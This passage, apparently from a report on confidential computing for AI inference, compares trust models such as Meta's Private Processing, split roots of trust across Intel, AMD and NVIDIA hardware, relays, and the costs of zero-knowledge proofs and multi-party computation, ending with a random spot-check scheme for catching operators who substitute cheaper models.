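**Meta's Private Processing**, the service behind WhatsApp's AI features, relies on AMD's root of trust. Because AMD is a separate company, Meta couldn't forge a report without AMD's help or an attack on its hardware, but users are exposed to every flaw in AMD's processors. Meta's log of approved host identities should block a key stolen from someone else's server, but not one stolen from Meta's own. A fresh key for each connection limits what an attacker can decrypt later, and a third-party relay hides the user's address from Meta. Trail of Bits' audit before launch led to several fixes. The relay flaw in attested TLS (CVE-2026-33697) came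 to light afterwards, which suggests that even a competent audit can miss a lot.

Anthropic has published a design rather than a service. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system for ordinary server TEEs, calls Anthropic's design high-level. Its root of trust would depend on the hardware that Anthropic or its cloud company chose. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* adopts the design's principle that attestation should be mutual, because the developer and the user both send something valuable to the rented server and each needs evidence before doing so.

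A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, estimates a chance of about 70% that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. The post lists as an advantage that the same protection secures both the model weights and users' queries. This benefits users by giving the developer a selfish reason to maintain the protection well, but it also means that one failure can expose both the weights and the queries.

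### Splitting trust between vendors

Using two vendors' roots of trust reduces the risk of loss only if an attacker has to break both. If each root has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of loss falls to 0.01% when the attacker needs both, but rises to about 2% when either is enough.

Many systems with two vendors are of the weaker kind, in which a failure at either vendor can break the protection. When an Intel or AMD processor is paired with an NVIDIA GPU, for example, the weights and prompts are readable on both chips. Cohere's service can run on AMD processors while Intel's attestation service checks the reports. An attacker with a stolen AMD key can forge a report whose signature passes Intel's check, and if Intel's service fails, it may approve a machine that AMD's certificates would have excluded.

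The decryption key for the weights is easier to split. The developer can pick a random number *a* as long as the key *K*, compute *b* = *K* ⊕ *a*, and store *a* on a key server with an Intel processor and *b* on one with an AMD processor. An attacker who breaks only one of these key servers learns nothing about *K*. But the AI server has to collect both parts and decrypt the weights before it can use them, and from then on the secrecy of the key and the weights depends on the AI server's own chips.

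Using servers from two hardware vendors can give a user better assurance about which model is running. The user sends the same prompt to an Intel server and an AMD server and compares the answers, so an attacker has to substitute the model on both to avoid detection. This doubles the cost of every answer. The comparison also has to allow for small differences, because different hardware rounds numbers differently and a tiny rounding difference can change a word. The prompt is also on two servers, so it leaks if the security of either one fails. The arrangement therefore best suits users who care more about being able to rely on the answer than about keeping the prompt secret.

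A relay splits trust more successfully because it divides the information between two companies. The relay company knows who sent a request, the AI company knows what the request contains, and neither needs the other's information to do its job.

### Cryptography in place of trusted hardware

Cryptographic methods could remove the need to trust the chip vendor. Allen and colleagues distinguish proofs that a computation was correct from methods that keep its data confidential, and an AI service would often need both.

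A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. A TEE failure would not affect the proof, because the user checks the mathematics instead of a machine's signature. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that producing such proofs slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. At a factor of 1,000, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take almost three hours. The computer that constructs the proof also has to see the weights and the prompt, so the proof would replace attestation as evidence of which model ran but would not help keep prompts secret.

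Secure multi-party computation protects the prompt as long as the parties don't pool what they know. But Allen and colleagues cite a speed of five minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters, so a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. Larger models would presumably be slower.

At these prices, neither method can replace TEEs for an ordinary chat service, but proofs could still be useful for spot checks. The operator would commit to a record of the model's weights and all its answers, and an auditor would then choose some answers at random and demand proofs for them. If the operator had used a cheaper model for a fraction *f* of the answers, *k* checks would catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. Sixty checks would have about a 95% chance of detecting an operator who cheats on one answer in 20. The cost depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size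 of the service. These checks would not detect an operator who runs the right model but secretly copies the prompts.
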